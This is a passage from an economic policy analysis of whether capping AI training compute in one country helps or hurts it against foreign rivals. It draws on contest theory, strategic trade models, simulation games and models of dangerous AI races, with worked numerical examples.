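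Another assumption is that compute is the only way to compete. Liu and colleagues mention that developers of large language models divide their budgets among compute, data and talent. Suppose the home country can replace each unit of compute above its cap with better algorithms or data that cost 1.5 units. Siegel's theorem allows for such differences in cost, and the only cost that affects the home country's average gain is the cost of matching the rival's reach. Under a cap of 3, the home country can match the rival's 6 by buying 3 units of compute and spending 4.5 on the other inputs, for a total of 7.5. Its average gain is then 2.5 instead of 4, and it wins 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7.5 per cent if it had no substitute. It keeps some advantage as long as the substitute costs less than about 2.3 times as much as the compute it replaces.

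This may be the most important qualification in practice, at least for a cap on training runs. But if nothing can replace compute beyond some point, the cap is again an absolute limit.

The model also assumes that the loser recovers nothing, whereas a developer that loses the race can still use its data centres to serve customers. However, Siegel shows that a contestant's average gain stays the same if it recovers some but not all of its spending when it loses.

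The number of prizes matters more. With two equal prizes, the threshold is the third-highest reach. Suppose the world has room for two leading AI industries, and a third country with a reach of 2 also competes. The home country gains 10 − 2 = 8 without a cap and still gains 8 with a cap of 3, because the third country can't push it out of both places. The home country loses its advantage only if the cap falls below 2. When the prizes differ in value, the contestant who values winning most may no longer gain the most, according to *The Role of the Second Prize in All-Pay Auctions*.

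A capped country may also have to choose among prizes when there are several. Liu and colleagues construct an equilibrium for two prizes in which the side with the smaller budget either bids on only one prize or bids less on one as it bids more on the other. A capped United States might, for example, concentrate on software and compete less in robotics.

All these models treat the value of winning as fixed. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (Betto and Thomas, 2023) lets each side's spending change what the prize is worth, as it would if faster AI development made the winner's position more dangerous. In this model, a contestant with higher costs and a lower valuation can sometimes gain more than its opponent. In some settings, a contestant could even benefit from committing to a handicap that raises its own cost of competing. This leaves open the possibility that one-sided restraint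 would help the country that adopts it, but the handicap in the paper doesn't impose a ceiling as a cap does, and the paper doesn't apply the result to AI.

### Head starts and handicaps

Kirkegaard (2012), in *Favoritism in asymmetric contests*, studies contests whose rules favour one side. He distinguishes a handicap, which reduces a contestant's score by a fixed percentage, from a head start, which adds a fixed bonus. Unlike a handicap, a cap leaves low bids unchanged and rules out high ones.

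A 25 per cent tax on home compute would handicap the home country, since each dollar would buy 20 per cent less. In the example, it would lower the country's chance from 70 to 62.5 per cent and its average gain from 4 to 2.5. The tax would have to reach 67 per cent before the gain fell to zero. A tax therefore reduces the advantage gradually, whereas a cap removes it at a single point. But a tax doesn't necessarily slow the race. The 25 per cent tax raises the two countries' combined compute from 4.8 to 5.25 because the rival competes harder. In Kirkegaard's model, where contestants don't know each other's valuations, handicapping the stronger side also may or may not increase total effort.

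A technological lead acts like a head start. Suppose the home country's better algorithms are worth 2 units of compute before it spends anything. It then needs only 4 units to match the rival's reach of 6, so a cap does no harm unless it is below 4. Below 4, the head start doesn't improve the home country's odds at all. Under a cap of 3, the home country still wins only 7.5 per cent of the time, because the rival spends 2 more units to offset the head start.

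In *Optimal Favoritism in All-Pay Auctions and Lottery Contests*, Franke, Leininger and Wasser found that head starts raise total spending more than percentage advantages do in the all-pay auction, but less in the lottery contest. So the effect of a given lead on the race also depends on how reliably the highest effort wins.

*All-Pay Contests with Constraints*, an unfinished draft by Pastine and Pastine (2011), revisits a model by Adam Meirowitz in which an incumbent and a challenger face the same campaign spending limit. If neither candidate has a head start, the tie-breaking rule determines who benefits from the limit. If the incumbent has even a small head start, the limit always helps the incumbent, who wins when both candidates spend the maximum.

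A leading country would benefit in the same way from a limit that also bound its rival. With a head start of 2 and no limits, the home country in the example wins 73 per cent of the time. A limit of 3 on both sides raises its chance to 96 per cent, while the same limit on the home country alone lowers it to 7.5 per cent.

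## Does less rivalry at home make a country stronger or weaker abroad?

Limiting rivalry at home makes a country stronger abroad if it stops spending that only helps domestic firms compete with one another, and weaker if that spending also helps them compete with foreign firms. Training compute mostly helps with both, since a better American model takes customers from both American and Chinese competitors.

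Economists study this problem with nested contests, in which groups compete for a prize and members compete within each group. Suppose the home country has two labs and the foreign rival has one. The prize is worth 100 to the lab that ends up with it, and every contest is a lottery contest.

### When the home labs fight over the prize afterwards

*Group competition for rents* (Katz and Tokatlidu, 1996) analyses a two-stage contest in which groups first compete for a prize and the members of the winning group then compete over who gets it. *Distributional Conflict and Jurisdictional Organization* (Wärneryd, 1997) applies the same idea to federal states, where regions compete for central funds and districts then compete for the winning region's share. In AI, countries might first compete over whose technology the world adopts, and the winning country's labs might then compete for the customers.

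In the last stage, if the home country has won, its two labs compete for 100. As in the earlier lottery contest between equal firms, each spends 25 and nets 25 on average. A national victory is therefore worth 25 to each home lab, but 100 to the foreign lab, which has no domestic competitor.

Let Y be what the home labs together spend on the international contest and Z what the foreign lab spends. The home country wins with probability Y/(Y + Z), and an extra unit of home spending raises this by Z/(Y + Z)². Each side spends until another unit brings in exactly what it costs:

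25 × Z/(Y + Z)² = 1 for a home lab

100 × Y/(Y + Z)² = 1 for the foreign lab

Together these give Y/Z = 25/100, so the home country has a 20 per cent chance. Its labs spend 4 between them and the foreign lab spends 16. *On the Relative Sequencing of Internal and External Rent-Seeking Contests* (Dasgupta and Gupta, 2024) gives the general formula, 1/(p² + 1), for the chance that a group of p equal members has against a single opponent.

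The country does badly because its labs expect to use up half of the prize fighting each other, and because each lab values only its own half of what remains.

Now suppose the government caps infighting, meaning what the labs spend only against each other, at 10 per lab. The published model has no cap, but adding one is simple. Each lab would like to spend more than 10, so both spend exactly 10, and a national victory is now worth 50 − 10 = 40 to each on average. The country's chance of winning rises to 40/140, or about 29 per cent.

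The home labs double their spending on the contest with the foreign lab, from 4 to about 8, and the foreign lab raises its own from 16 to about 20. Expected spending on infighting, which takes place only if the home country wins, falls from 10 to 6. Total expected spending across both stages still rises, from 30 to 34. A government could therefore strengthen its country by reducing rivalry at home, but it wouldn't slow the race.

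Even a complete ban on infighting would raise the country's chance only to 33 per cent, because each lab would still consider only its own half of the prize. The chance would reach 50 per cent only if the two labs acted as one.

### When the same compute counts in both contests

Suppose instead that each lab makes a single choice, how much compute to use for training, and that this compute counts against every competitor. The home labs spend e₁ and e₂ and the foreign lab spends z. The home country wins with probability (e₁ + e₂)/(e₁ + e₂ + z), and if it does, lab 1 gets the prize with probability e₁/(e₁ + e₂). Lab 1's overall chance is the product of the two:

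e₁/(e₁ + e₂ + z)

The home total cancels out, so the nested contest becomes a single contest among three labs. Hausken (2005), in *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models*, quotes the economist Michelle Garfinkel as observing that work on collective rent-seeking typically treats the two levels of conflict as one in this way.

If a lab spends e and all three labs spend T in total, it stops increasing its spending when 100 × (T − e)/T² = 1. When the labs are equal, T = 3e, so each spends 22.2. The home country has two of the three labs, so it wins 67 per cent of the time.

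A cap of 10 on each home lab brings their total down to 20, though both would spend more if the law allowed it. The foreign lab's best response is √(100 × 20) − 20, or about 24.7. The home country's chance therefore falls to 20/44.7, about 45 per cent, and total compute falls from 67 to 45.

| Cap per home lab | Home country's chance if the cap covers only later infighting | Home country's chance if the capped compute counts in both contests |
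|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 67% |
| 20 | 23% | 63% |
| 10 | 29% | 45% |
| 5 | 31% | 32% |

The cap can do harm even when the contests overlap only partly. Suppose each unit of a home lab's compute counts fully against the other home lab but only half as much against the foreign one. The home country then wins 40 per cent of the time without a cap and 32 per cent with a cap of 10.

So whether a cap makes a country stronger or weaker abroad depends on whether the capped effort also helps it compete there. AI firms spend some of their money in ways that do little for their country, such as advertising to domestic customers or outbidding one another for a fixed supply of chips. Limiting this spending could help the country, but a limit on training compute is closer to the case in the right-hand column of the table.

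### When the infighting happens, and how many labs take part

A cap on infighting helped in the example because the labs expected to fight each other after a national victory. If they instead fight each other and the foreign lab at the same time, they pay for the infighting whether or not their country wins, so that cost no longer makes victory less attractive. Victory is worth 50 to each lab, and the country's chance of winning is 50/150, or 33 per cent. The cap saves the labs money but doesn't change this chance.

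If the domestic labs instead compete with each other first, the winner faces the foreign lab alone for the whole prize. The country then has an even chance of winning, and again a cap on competition between its own labs doesn't change that.

The formulas in Dasgupta and Gupta also show the effect of adding home labs, again when the foreign rival has one lab and nobody faces a cap.

| Home labs | Infighting afterwards | Infighting at the same time | Infighting beforehand | Same compute counts in both contests |
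|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 20% | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 5 | 4% | 17% | 50% | 83% |

With five labs, roughly the number in the United States, the same country has either a 4 or an 83 per cent chance of winning, depending on how the contest at home is linked to the one abroad. The number of competitors alone is therefore a poor guide to a country's strength abroad. This matters for caps because a common cap can draw in more firms.

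Firms don't always prefer the order of contests that gives their country the best odds. In the two-lab example, each home lab gains 3 on average if it faces the foreign lab first and 2.8 if it faces both rivals at once, although the country's odds are better in the second case. Settling the domestic contest first would be best for both the labs, at 6.25 each, and the country, but it works only if the foreign rival waits. Dasgupta and Gupta compare this with Chiang Kai-shek's policy of fighting the Chinese Communists before the Japanese, which he abandoned in 1937. They think a country that kept avoiding an outside enemy would probably be defeated. A foreign AI developer would presumably keep training while American firms settled who should lead.

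Settling the domestic contest first may also discourage the losers. In the model in *Contests Within and Between Groups* (Bhattacharya and Rampal, 2023), members of each group first compete for a larger share of any reward the group later wins, and then the groups compete. Members who lose the internal contest put less effort into the external one. The even odds in the table are unaffected only because the losing labs drop out and the winner needs no help from them.

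The amount of infighting also depends on whether the prize is fixed. For two groups of ten, Hausken finds that members put 180 times as much into fighting within their group as into fighting the other group if the prize is a fixed sum. If the prize consists of what the members produce, they put about the same into each. AI firms create much of the value they compete for, so models with a fixed prize probably exaggerate how much infighting crowds out competition abroad.

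### Does competition abroad reduce infighting at home?

In the examples so far, labs can always buy more effort. In practice, chips and engineers are scarce, and a lab that uses them against one competitor can't use them against another.

In *Simultaneous inter- and intra-group conflicts*, Münster (2004) models people who divide a fixed amount of time among production, infighting and competition with other groups. Suppose four people form two groups, effort matters equally in both contests, and output is proportional to productive work. Each person then spends half of their time on infighting, a quarter on competing with the other group and a quarter on production. If each group instead divides half of its winnings equally, whatever its members do, people gain less from infighting. They then spend a third of their time on each activity, so less conflict within groups leads to more competition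 between them.

Members of a group also fight one another less when more is at stake between their group and others, which social scientists call the group cohesion effect. Münster notes that psychologists and anthropologists have found considerable evidence for this effect, but that it is much more doubtful whether greater cohesion makes a group compete harder against others. A government that limited rivalry at home to make its country stronger abroad would be relying on the more doubtful effect.

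The parallel with a compute cap is also incomplete. A cap on total compute would leave labs with less for both the domestic and the international contest, whereas a rule against using chips for infighting would free more of them for the international one. The changes in Münster's model also apply to every group, so they shift effort between the two contests without giving one group better odds than the other.

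The trade-off can be much sharper if winning depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts instead of their ratio. Under this assumption, Münster and Staal (2005) find in *War with Outsiders Makes Peace Inside* that groups typically fight internally or externally, but not both. For two groups of five, their conditions imply that members fight only within their own group unless a unit of effort is more than 1.6 times as decisive between the groups as within them. Near that threshold, a small change in the stakes could redirect all of the labs' competitive effort.

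The same paper considers groups that decide collectively how much each member must contribute to the external contest before the members choose how much to fight each other. The groups commit enough to the external contest to prevent any infighting. A government that directed its labs' compute towards the race with China would be doing something similar. Because this prevents infighting by increasing effort in the external contest, it offers little support for a cap meant to slow development.

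### How firms add up to national strength

In the examples, a country's strength was the sum of its labs' spending. *Group Contests with Internal Conflict and Power Asymmetry* (Choi, Chowdhury and Kim, 2014) shows that the effect of rivalry at home depends on how members' contributions are combined. The paper models two groups of two players, where one player in a group may have an advantage over the other. A group whose members are more equal has more infighting, but it may also put more effort into the external contest if its members' contributions complement each other.

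Their reasoning also applies to the example with one foreign lab and simultaneous contests. Suppose home lab A has an 80 per cent chance of beating home lab B. A national victory is then worth 80 to A and 20 to B, before the cost of competing with each other. If national strength is the sum of their efforts, only A contributes, because it has more to gain. The country's chance of winning is 80/180, or 44 per cent. If the labs were equally matched, victory would be worth 50 to each, and the country's chance would fall to 33 per cent.

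Now suppose the two labs' contributions are perfect complements, so that national strength equals the smaller contribution. B's weak incentive then limits the country to at best a 17 per cent chance. Making the labs equal raises this to 33 per cent.

| How the labs' efforts combine | Home country's chance with unequal labs | Home country's chance with equal labs |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two | 44% | 33% |
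| Smaller of the two | 17% | 33% |

A more even domestic contest therefore helps a country when its firms need each other and hurts it when they are substitutes. Chip designers, cloud providers and model developers need each other. The leading model developers are mostly substitutes, since OpenAI can advance without waiting for Anthropic. A cap on developers looks more like the second case.

A cap can have either effect only if it makes the labs more equal. In Choi and colleagues' model, the stronger and weaker players spend the same amount on infighting, so a common cap on that spending wouldn't change their odds against each other. A cap would change the odds if the stronger firm spent more, as it does in Che and Gale's model.

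Alternatively, national strength may depend only on the country's best model. In the first example of a cap, US firms A and B have 100 and 60 units of compute, Chinese firm C has 40, and the US limit is 50. If a country's strength is the sum of its firms' compute, the cap reduces the US share of total strength from 80 to 71 per cent. If only each country's largest developer counts, the US share falls from 71 to 56 per cent, as A's chance against C did. A cap of 60 would not affect B but would still reduce US strength by two-fifths on this measure.

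Even when only the best model counts, a country's total compute can matter more than the size of its largest developer. If success depends heavily on luck, each unit of compute has the same chance of producing the best model, so a country's chance of leading equals its share of all countries' compute, however its firms divide it. The largest developer matters most when scale determines quality, because smaller runs can't then combine to match a larger one. A cap on each run would do the most damage in that case.

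Some benefits of national leadership, such as prestige or security, go to every firm in the country. Dasgupta and Guha Neogi (2017), in *Between-Group Contests over Group-Specific Public Goods with Within-Group Fragmentation*, study contests for this kind of prize when there is no infighting within groups. The more fragmented group still gets less, because each subgroup ignores how its effort benefits the others. Suppose two communities have equal populations, one has five equal subgroups and the other has two, and the harm from losing rises with the square of the share lost. The community with five subgroups then gets 39 per cent of the prize. It may still be better off than if it were less divided, because its members put less effort into the contest.

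### The parallel in trade policy

Trade economists have studied a closely related problem, in which a government decides whether to help or restrain its own exporters. In the early 1980s, James Brander and Barbara Spencer showed how a subsidy could help a home firm take profits from a foreign one. In their models, two firms choose how much to sell in a third country, and the price falls as total sales rise.

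Suppose price minus unit cost equals 100 minus total output. Without a subsidy, each firm sells 33.3 units and earns 1,111. If a subsidy leads the home firm to sell 50, the foreign firm cuts its sales to 25. The home firm then earns 1,250, excluding the subsidy, which only moves money from taxpayers to the firm. The country gains because the subsidy makes the home firm's threat of high output credible.

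A cap can help a country with several exporters by limiting their output and so reducing competition among them, although it would otherwise seem to be a mistake because it does the opposite of a subsidy. Each exporter lowers the price for the others and ignores the harm. *International Trade Policy for Oligopolistic Industries* (Dixit, 1984) gives a rule for which effect prevails. With linear demand and equal costs, a country gains by restraining its exporters when they outnumber the foreign firms by more than one.

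The rule takes a few lines to derive. Let there be n home firms and m foreign firms, and let the home firms sell X in total. Each foreign firm's best response is to sell (100 − X)/(m + 1). The profit on each unit is the same amount, so the home firms earn

X(100 − X)/(m + 1)

This is highest when X is 50, whatever the number of foreign firms. Without any policy, the home firms sell 100n/(n + m + 1), which is more than 50 only if n is greater than m + 1.

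| Home firms against foreign firms | Policy | Home sales | Home profit | Home market share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four against two | None | 57.1 | 816 | 67% |
| Four against two | Restrain to 50 | 50 | 833 | 60% |
| Three against three | None | 42.9 | 612 | 50% |
| Three against three | Restrain to 40 | 40 | 600 | 47% |
| Three against three | Expand to 50 | 50 | 625 | 57% |

When four home firms compete with two foreign ones, restraint raises home profit by about 2 per cent. When there are three of each, the home firms already sell too little from their country's point of view, so restraint lowers their profit by 2 per cent, and a subsidy would have raised it.

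With the five American developers and four Chinese ones named earlier, the rule gives exactly 50, so neither restraint nor a subsidy would benefit the country. One more developer on either side would change that answer. This makes the rule a fragile basis for policy, and the large differences in these firms' costs and size weaken it further.

Most of the trade models also ignore effects that run through markets for labour and other inputs, so their results on strategic trade policy may be incomplete (Colacicco 2023). In *Targeted Export Promotion with Several Oligopolistic Industries*, Dixit and Grossman (1984) consider several industries that draw on the same scarce input. If the industries are alike and use the input in fixed proportion to output, the best policy is free trade. By the same logic, engineers who left a capped AI industry could help other exporters, so the country's loss would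 be smaller than its AI firms' loss.

Any gain the firms make may come from charging customers more. Krishna, then an economist at Harvard, showed that when firms compete on price, voluntary limits on exports push them towards collusion. A limit on the compute used to serve customers might do the same in AI, since a lab that can't take on more users has little reason to cut its prices. Some of the customers paying more would be in the home country.

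### Why higher profits can mean a weaker position

Profit is a poor measure of success if the government wants its country to lead. When four home firms face two foreign ones, restraint raises home profit by 2 per cent but lowers the home market share from 67 to 60 per cent. The foreign firms' combined profit rises 36 per cent, from 408 to 556. That may be acceptable in a market for ordinary goods, but in a race for AI leadership the foreign firms could spend the extra money on chips.

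The same conflict arises in the contest among three labs. Without a cap, each home lab gains 11.1 on average. With a cap of 10, it gains 12.4, because it saves more on compute than it loses in expected winnings. The home labs could therefore favour the cap even though it cuts their country's chance of winning from 67 to 45 per cent. The foreign lab's average gain rises far more, from 11.1 to 30.6.

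The best cap for the home labs is slightly looser. If they spend Y in total, the foreign lab's best response brings the spending of all three to 10√Y. The home labs' expected winnings are then also 10√Y, and their joint gain is 10√Y − Y. This peaks at 25 when Y is 25, so the best cap is 12.5 per lab. The country's chance of winning is then 50 per cent. A government would consider this policy a success if it judged it by its firms' profits, but not if it judged it by leadership.

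A country that trains weaker AI models this year may also start the next round from further behind, whereas a firm that sells less this year can usually sell more the next. The trade models describe a single round, so they can't show how such losses build up.

### Rivalry between firms and states in simulation games

Simulation games let firms and governments compete in the same game without fixing in advance how the two levels of competition interact. In *Intelligence Rising*, players act as governments and AI companies over several simulated years. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes an early version with eight players, two each for the American government, the Chinese government, Alphabet and Tencent. Each organisation assigned a limited number of researchers to projects, and dice determined whether the projects succeeded. Each country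 had only one company, so this version included competition between states but not between firms in the same country.

Later games could include several companies from the same country. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of three facilitators who ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Companies usually raced one another, often poaching each other's researchers. They stressed safety when they spoke to governments but often neglected it internally. Players tended to form national blocs, and in most games governments competed through their companies, using funding, contracts or partnerships. In a large minority, governments competed directly, which often required them to take control of the companies' work.

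When the American and Chinese governments intervened little, American companies had a better chance of being first to develop AI that would change society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. This fits the model in which rivalry at home also builds strength abroad. But such races sometimes led China to respond with force, more often when two American companies were racing each other and neglecting safety. Domestic rivalry can therefore make a country faster but less secure, and models whose only outcome is who wins the prize leave out that loss of security.

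The games are weak evidence about cause and effect because the findings are the facilitators' reflections, and nobody compared otherwise identical games with and without domestic rivalry. The designers also built in the assumption that companies race ahead unless governments act. The games are therefore more useful for identifying possible consequences, such as a foreign attack, than for estimating how often a cap would cause them.

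## Does the foreign rival speed up or slow down in response?

A trailing rival usually speeds up a little when a cap narrows the leader's lead, but slows down again if the cap leaves the rival well ahead. If the race could end in disaster for both countries, the rival may stop racing altogether, but only if it fears the disaster enough compared with what it could win. Both answers are based only on the rival's immediate interest, and leave out bargaining and any hope that restraint today will earn restraint later.

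### The follower's best response

Suppose leadership is worth 200 to the home country, which is ahead, and 100 to the foreign follower, and the two compete in a lottery contest. If the home country spends x and the follower spends y, the follower's best response is y = 10√x − x and the home country's is x = √(200y) − y. Both equations hold when x is 44.4 and y is 22.2, so the home country spends twice as much as the follower and wins 67 per cent of the time.

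A cap lowers the leader's effort, x. The follower's effort changes at a rate of 5/√x − 1 as x rises, so lowering x increases the follower's effort when x is above 25 and reduces it when x is below 25. As the cap falls from 44.4 to 25, the follower's effort therefore rises from 22.2 to a peak of 25. It then declines as the cap tightens further, but returns to 22.2 only at a cap of 11.1, a quarter of the leader's original effort.

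| Cap on the home leader | Home effort | Follower's effort | Home country's chance | Follower's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4 | 22.2 | 67% | 33% |
| 30 | 30 | 24.8 | 55% | 45% |
| 25 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 50% |
| 16 | 16 | 24 | 40% | 60% |
| 11.1 | 11.1 | 22.2 | 33% | 67% |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 20% | 80% |

The follower reacts this way because extra effort changes the odds most when the two sides are level. A country that is far behind or far ahead gains little from one more unit of effort.

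The follower's increase is small in this example. Under a cap of 25, the home country spends 19.4 less and the follower spends 2.8 more, offsetting about a seventh of the cut. Total effort falls under every cap. But in the all-pay auction, a cap just below the rival's reach more than doubled the rival's average effort.

A follower that starts further behind raises its effort by a larger proportion when the leader is capped. If leadership is worth 50 to the follower, it begins with an effort of 8 against the leader's 32, and capping the leader at 12.5 raises the follower's effort by more than half, to 12.5. The follower would spend less than it did at the start only if the cap cut the leader below a sixteenth of its original effort. American companies spend far more than twice as much as Chinese ones, so by this logic almost any American cap would give Chinese developers a reason to spend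 more, provided they could get the chips.

### A cap on the country that is behind

The effect reverses if the capped country is the weaker one. Suppose the home country is now the follower, with a prize of 100, and the foreign leader's prize is 200. If the home country's effort is y, the leader's best response is √(200y) − y, which rises until y reaches 50. Without a cap, the home country's effort is only 22.2, so any cap below that level makes the leader reduce its effort. A cap of 11.1 lowers the leader's effort from 44.4 to 36, but the home country's chance of winning still falls from 33 to 24 per cent.

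Dixit (1987), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, studied contests in which one contestant commits to its effort before the other chooses. A favourite that commits first spends more than it would if both chose at once, and an underdog that commits first spends less. In the example, if the leader (the favourite) committed first, it would spend 100 and the follower would give up. If the follower committed first, it would spend 12.5 and the leader would spend 37.5. The follower would then win only a quarter of the time, but its average gain would rise from 11.1 to 12.5.

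A cap is also a commitment, and a trailing country that caps itself can save enough money to end up better off, as long as it cares more about its net gain than about winning. A leading country makes the wrong commitment by capping itself, because a cap of 25 lowers its average gain from 88.9 to 75 and raises the follower's from 11.1 to 25.

Kirkegaard (2024), in *Log-Supermodular Contests*, found the lottery contest's hump-shaped response in a broad family of contests in which luck plays a part and the best performance wins. The result allows the two sides to differ in their costs and in how much they value the prize, but they must turn effort into performance in the same way. If they don't, the favourite may no longer slow down when the underdog does. Because the two sides' chances of winning add up to one, the underdog may then no longer speed up when the favourite slows down.

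That condition may well fail in AI. Chinese developers who depend on distillation, smuggled chips and more efficient models compete differently from American developers who build ever larger data centres. Kirkegaard also points out that the size of the response is unpredictable even where its direction is predictable.

### A disaster that harms both sides

In the contests described so far, a country that races risks only its own money. Gan's condition for rival labs added a shared danger to the domestic contest, and a similar idea applies between states. The idea goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), and later work on dangerous AI races has built on that paper's model.

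In that model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the "enmity" between the teams. When e is 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

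Suppose there are two teams, both know that the leader is ahead by D, and the leader chooses safety s. The follower can overtake by setting its own safety just below s − D, which is also about what winning would then be worth to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). It therefore holds back as long as

s(1 − e) ≥ s − D, or s ≤ D/e

The leader chooses the highest level of safety at which the follower still holds back. That level is the lead divided by the enmity (D/e), or full safety if the lead is larger than the enmity. With a lead of 0.5 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.5 and the chance of a disaster is 50%.

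Armstrong and colleagues' model doesn't include a cap, but one is easy to add, and the result depends on what the cap does. A cap might reduce the leader's capability but leave its firms free to decide how careful to be. If the lead then shrinks from 0.5 to 0.2, the leader cuts its safety to 0.2 to stay in front, and the probability of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per cent even if the follower doesn't speed up.

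Alternatively, the law might slow the leader by making it fully safe. The follower can then win by choosing any safety level below 1 − D, and does so if its enmity exceeds the lead. The results below assume an enmity of 1.

| Home country's lead | Probability of disaster without the law | Probability of disaster if the law makes the leader fully safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
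| 0.8 | 20% | 80% |

The follower wins in every row of the last column. When it is close behind, it can overtake a cautious leader while sacrificing little safety, so the law makes the world safer even though the home country loses. When it is far behind, it can overtake only by taking an enormous risk. A less hostile follower wouldn't take that risk. If its enmity is 0.6 and the lead is 0.8, it prefers to come second safely, and the leader can be fully safe with or without the law.

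These numbers are extreme because the higher score always wins, so even a desperate gamble is worthwhile. *Safety Not Guaranteed* uses a different model and also finds that hostility matters. If the two sides are only moderately adversarial, or the follower is not very capable, the follower doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

### How luck and information change the response

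Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, generalised this model to races between two states in which luck matters. A state whose score is higher than its rival's by d wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−md)), where e is now the mathematical constant and m measures how decisive the race is. A score advantage of 0.1 gives a state a 52 per cent chance of winning when m is 1 and a 65 per cent chance when m is 6. As m grows without limit, the state with the higher score becomes almost certain to win, as in the original model.

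Less decisive races are usually safer, because cutting corners improves a side's odds only a little. Suppose m is 1, enmity is at its maximum and the follower is 0.2 behind a fully safe leader. The follower wins 45 per cent of the time without taking any risk. If it took more risk, it would lose more from the danger than it gained from better odds, so it stays fully safe too. A rival is therefore less likely to answer a cap recklessly if it thinks progress depends on unpredictable discoveries than if it thinks the side with more compute is sure to win.

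A cap written into law also shows the rival how much compute the leader may use. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a state competes less if it learns it is far behind, but cuts corners to win if it learns it is close. In their main numerical example, public knowledge of both sides' capabilities makes the race more dangerous if m is above 6 and safer if it is below.

They illustrate this with the Cold War arms races. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of producing missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, but the United States did not give up. By 1961, when it learned that it was actually ahead, it had built 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 it had over 1,000. The Soviet satellite Sputnik, by contrast, publicly proved that the United States was narrowly behind, and the first American satellite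 followed four months later.

Neither case involves a leader that restrained itself, and the article gives only one example for each combination of gap size (large or small) and knowledge (public or private). It also mentions a case that fits the theory badly, because the leader did not relax when competition from its rival faded. The Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

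### Two states that can race or pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from May, is the paper closest to the question of a unilateral cap. It responds to critics of a moratorium on superintelligence, such as the American Enterprise Institute, which argued that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Two of its seven authors list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium.

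In the model, each of two states either races or pauses. If the winner raced, there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses control of its AI, which is a catastrophe for both. If the winner paused to make its system safe, there is no such chance. Pausing slows a state down as much as losing 0.15 of its capability. Four variables determine what each state does:

- The capability gap, Δ, measures how far ahead the leader is, taking compute, research and national wealth together.
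- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where a safe second place is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is measured against the value of a safe win, which is 1. At a C of 3, a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how much luck matters. When it is close to zero, the more capable state almost always wins.

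If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

Suppose the leader has paused. The follower would win with probability p if it paused too, and with a higher probability q if it raced. Racing brings it an expected benefit of W(q − p). It also brings a danger, because if the follower wins, there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses the prize and suffers the catastrophe as well. The expected cost is 0.15 × q × (1 + C), so the follower pauses if

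0.15 × (1 + C) ≥ W(1 − p/q)

The same reasoning gives a threshold for C in each of the four possible situations. With B standing for 0.15/σ, they are:

| Who pauses, and when | C must be at least |
|---|---|
| Leader, if the follower pauses | (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−B))(1 − P) − 1 |
| Leader, if the follower races | (0.85W/0.15)(e^B − 1)(1 − P) − 1 |
| Follower, if the leader pauses | (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−B))P − 1 |
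| Follower, if the leader races | (0.85W/0.15)(e^B − 1)P − 1 |

With a winner's advantage of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.1, which Roussel and colleagues call "informed enemies", the formulas give these thresholds:

| Leader's lead | Leader pauses if follower pauses | Leader pauses if follower races | Follower pauses if leader pauses | Follower pauses if leader races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
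| 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 13.4 |
| 0.2 | Always | 1.4 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| 0.3 | Always | Always | 3.9 | 17.8 |

The paper sorts the outcomes into four "worlds". When the two states are level, both race if C is below 1.6 (Preemption). If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state makes the choice it expects the other to make, whether pausing or racing (Trust). Above 8.9, both pause whatever they expect (Safe Harmony).

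In the fourth world, Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races anyway. With a lead of 0.2, this happens when C is between 1.4 and 3.6. The leader's chance of winning falls to 62 per cent, from 88 per cent if both race. The probability of catastrophe falls from 15 to about 6 per cent, because only a win by the follower is now dangerous. A leader that fears catastrophe this much prefers the lower risk, even with a lower chance of winning.

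The two follower columns show how the rival responds to a unilateral pause. When the lead is 0.2, the follower won't pause against a racing leader unless it thinks a catastrophe is at least 16.4 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the leader pauses, the threshold drops to 3.6, because the follower gains more from pausing when the leader isn't adding to the danger, and it loses less ground. Unless uncertainty is very high, the leader's pause can therefore turn a racing follower into a pausing one but never the reverse.

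This looks like the opposite of the lottery contest, where restraint by the leader made the follower speed up. Part of the difference is that a state in this model can't race slightly harder, which is the response the lottery contest predicts. Roussel and colleagues suggest adding a middle option, in which a state continues development with more attention to safety. A cap that allowed some frontier training would also be a middle option, and it would probably affect the rival less than a full pause would.

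A larger lead makes the follower harder to restrain. A distant follower has little chance of winning, but it would cause a catastrophe only if it won, so that risk is also small. Its choice to race therefore depends on how much worse a catastrophe would be than losing, and on what share of its chance of winning comes from racing. That share grows with the lead. A larger lead also makes the leader more willing to pause alone, so the countries most willing to do so face the rivals least willing to join them.

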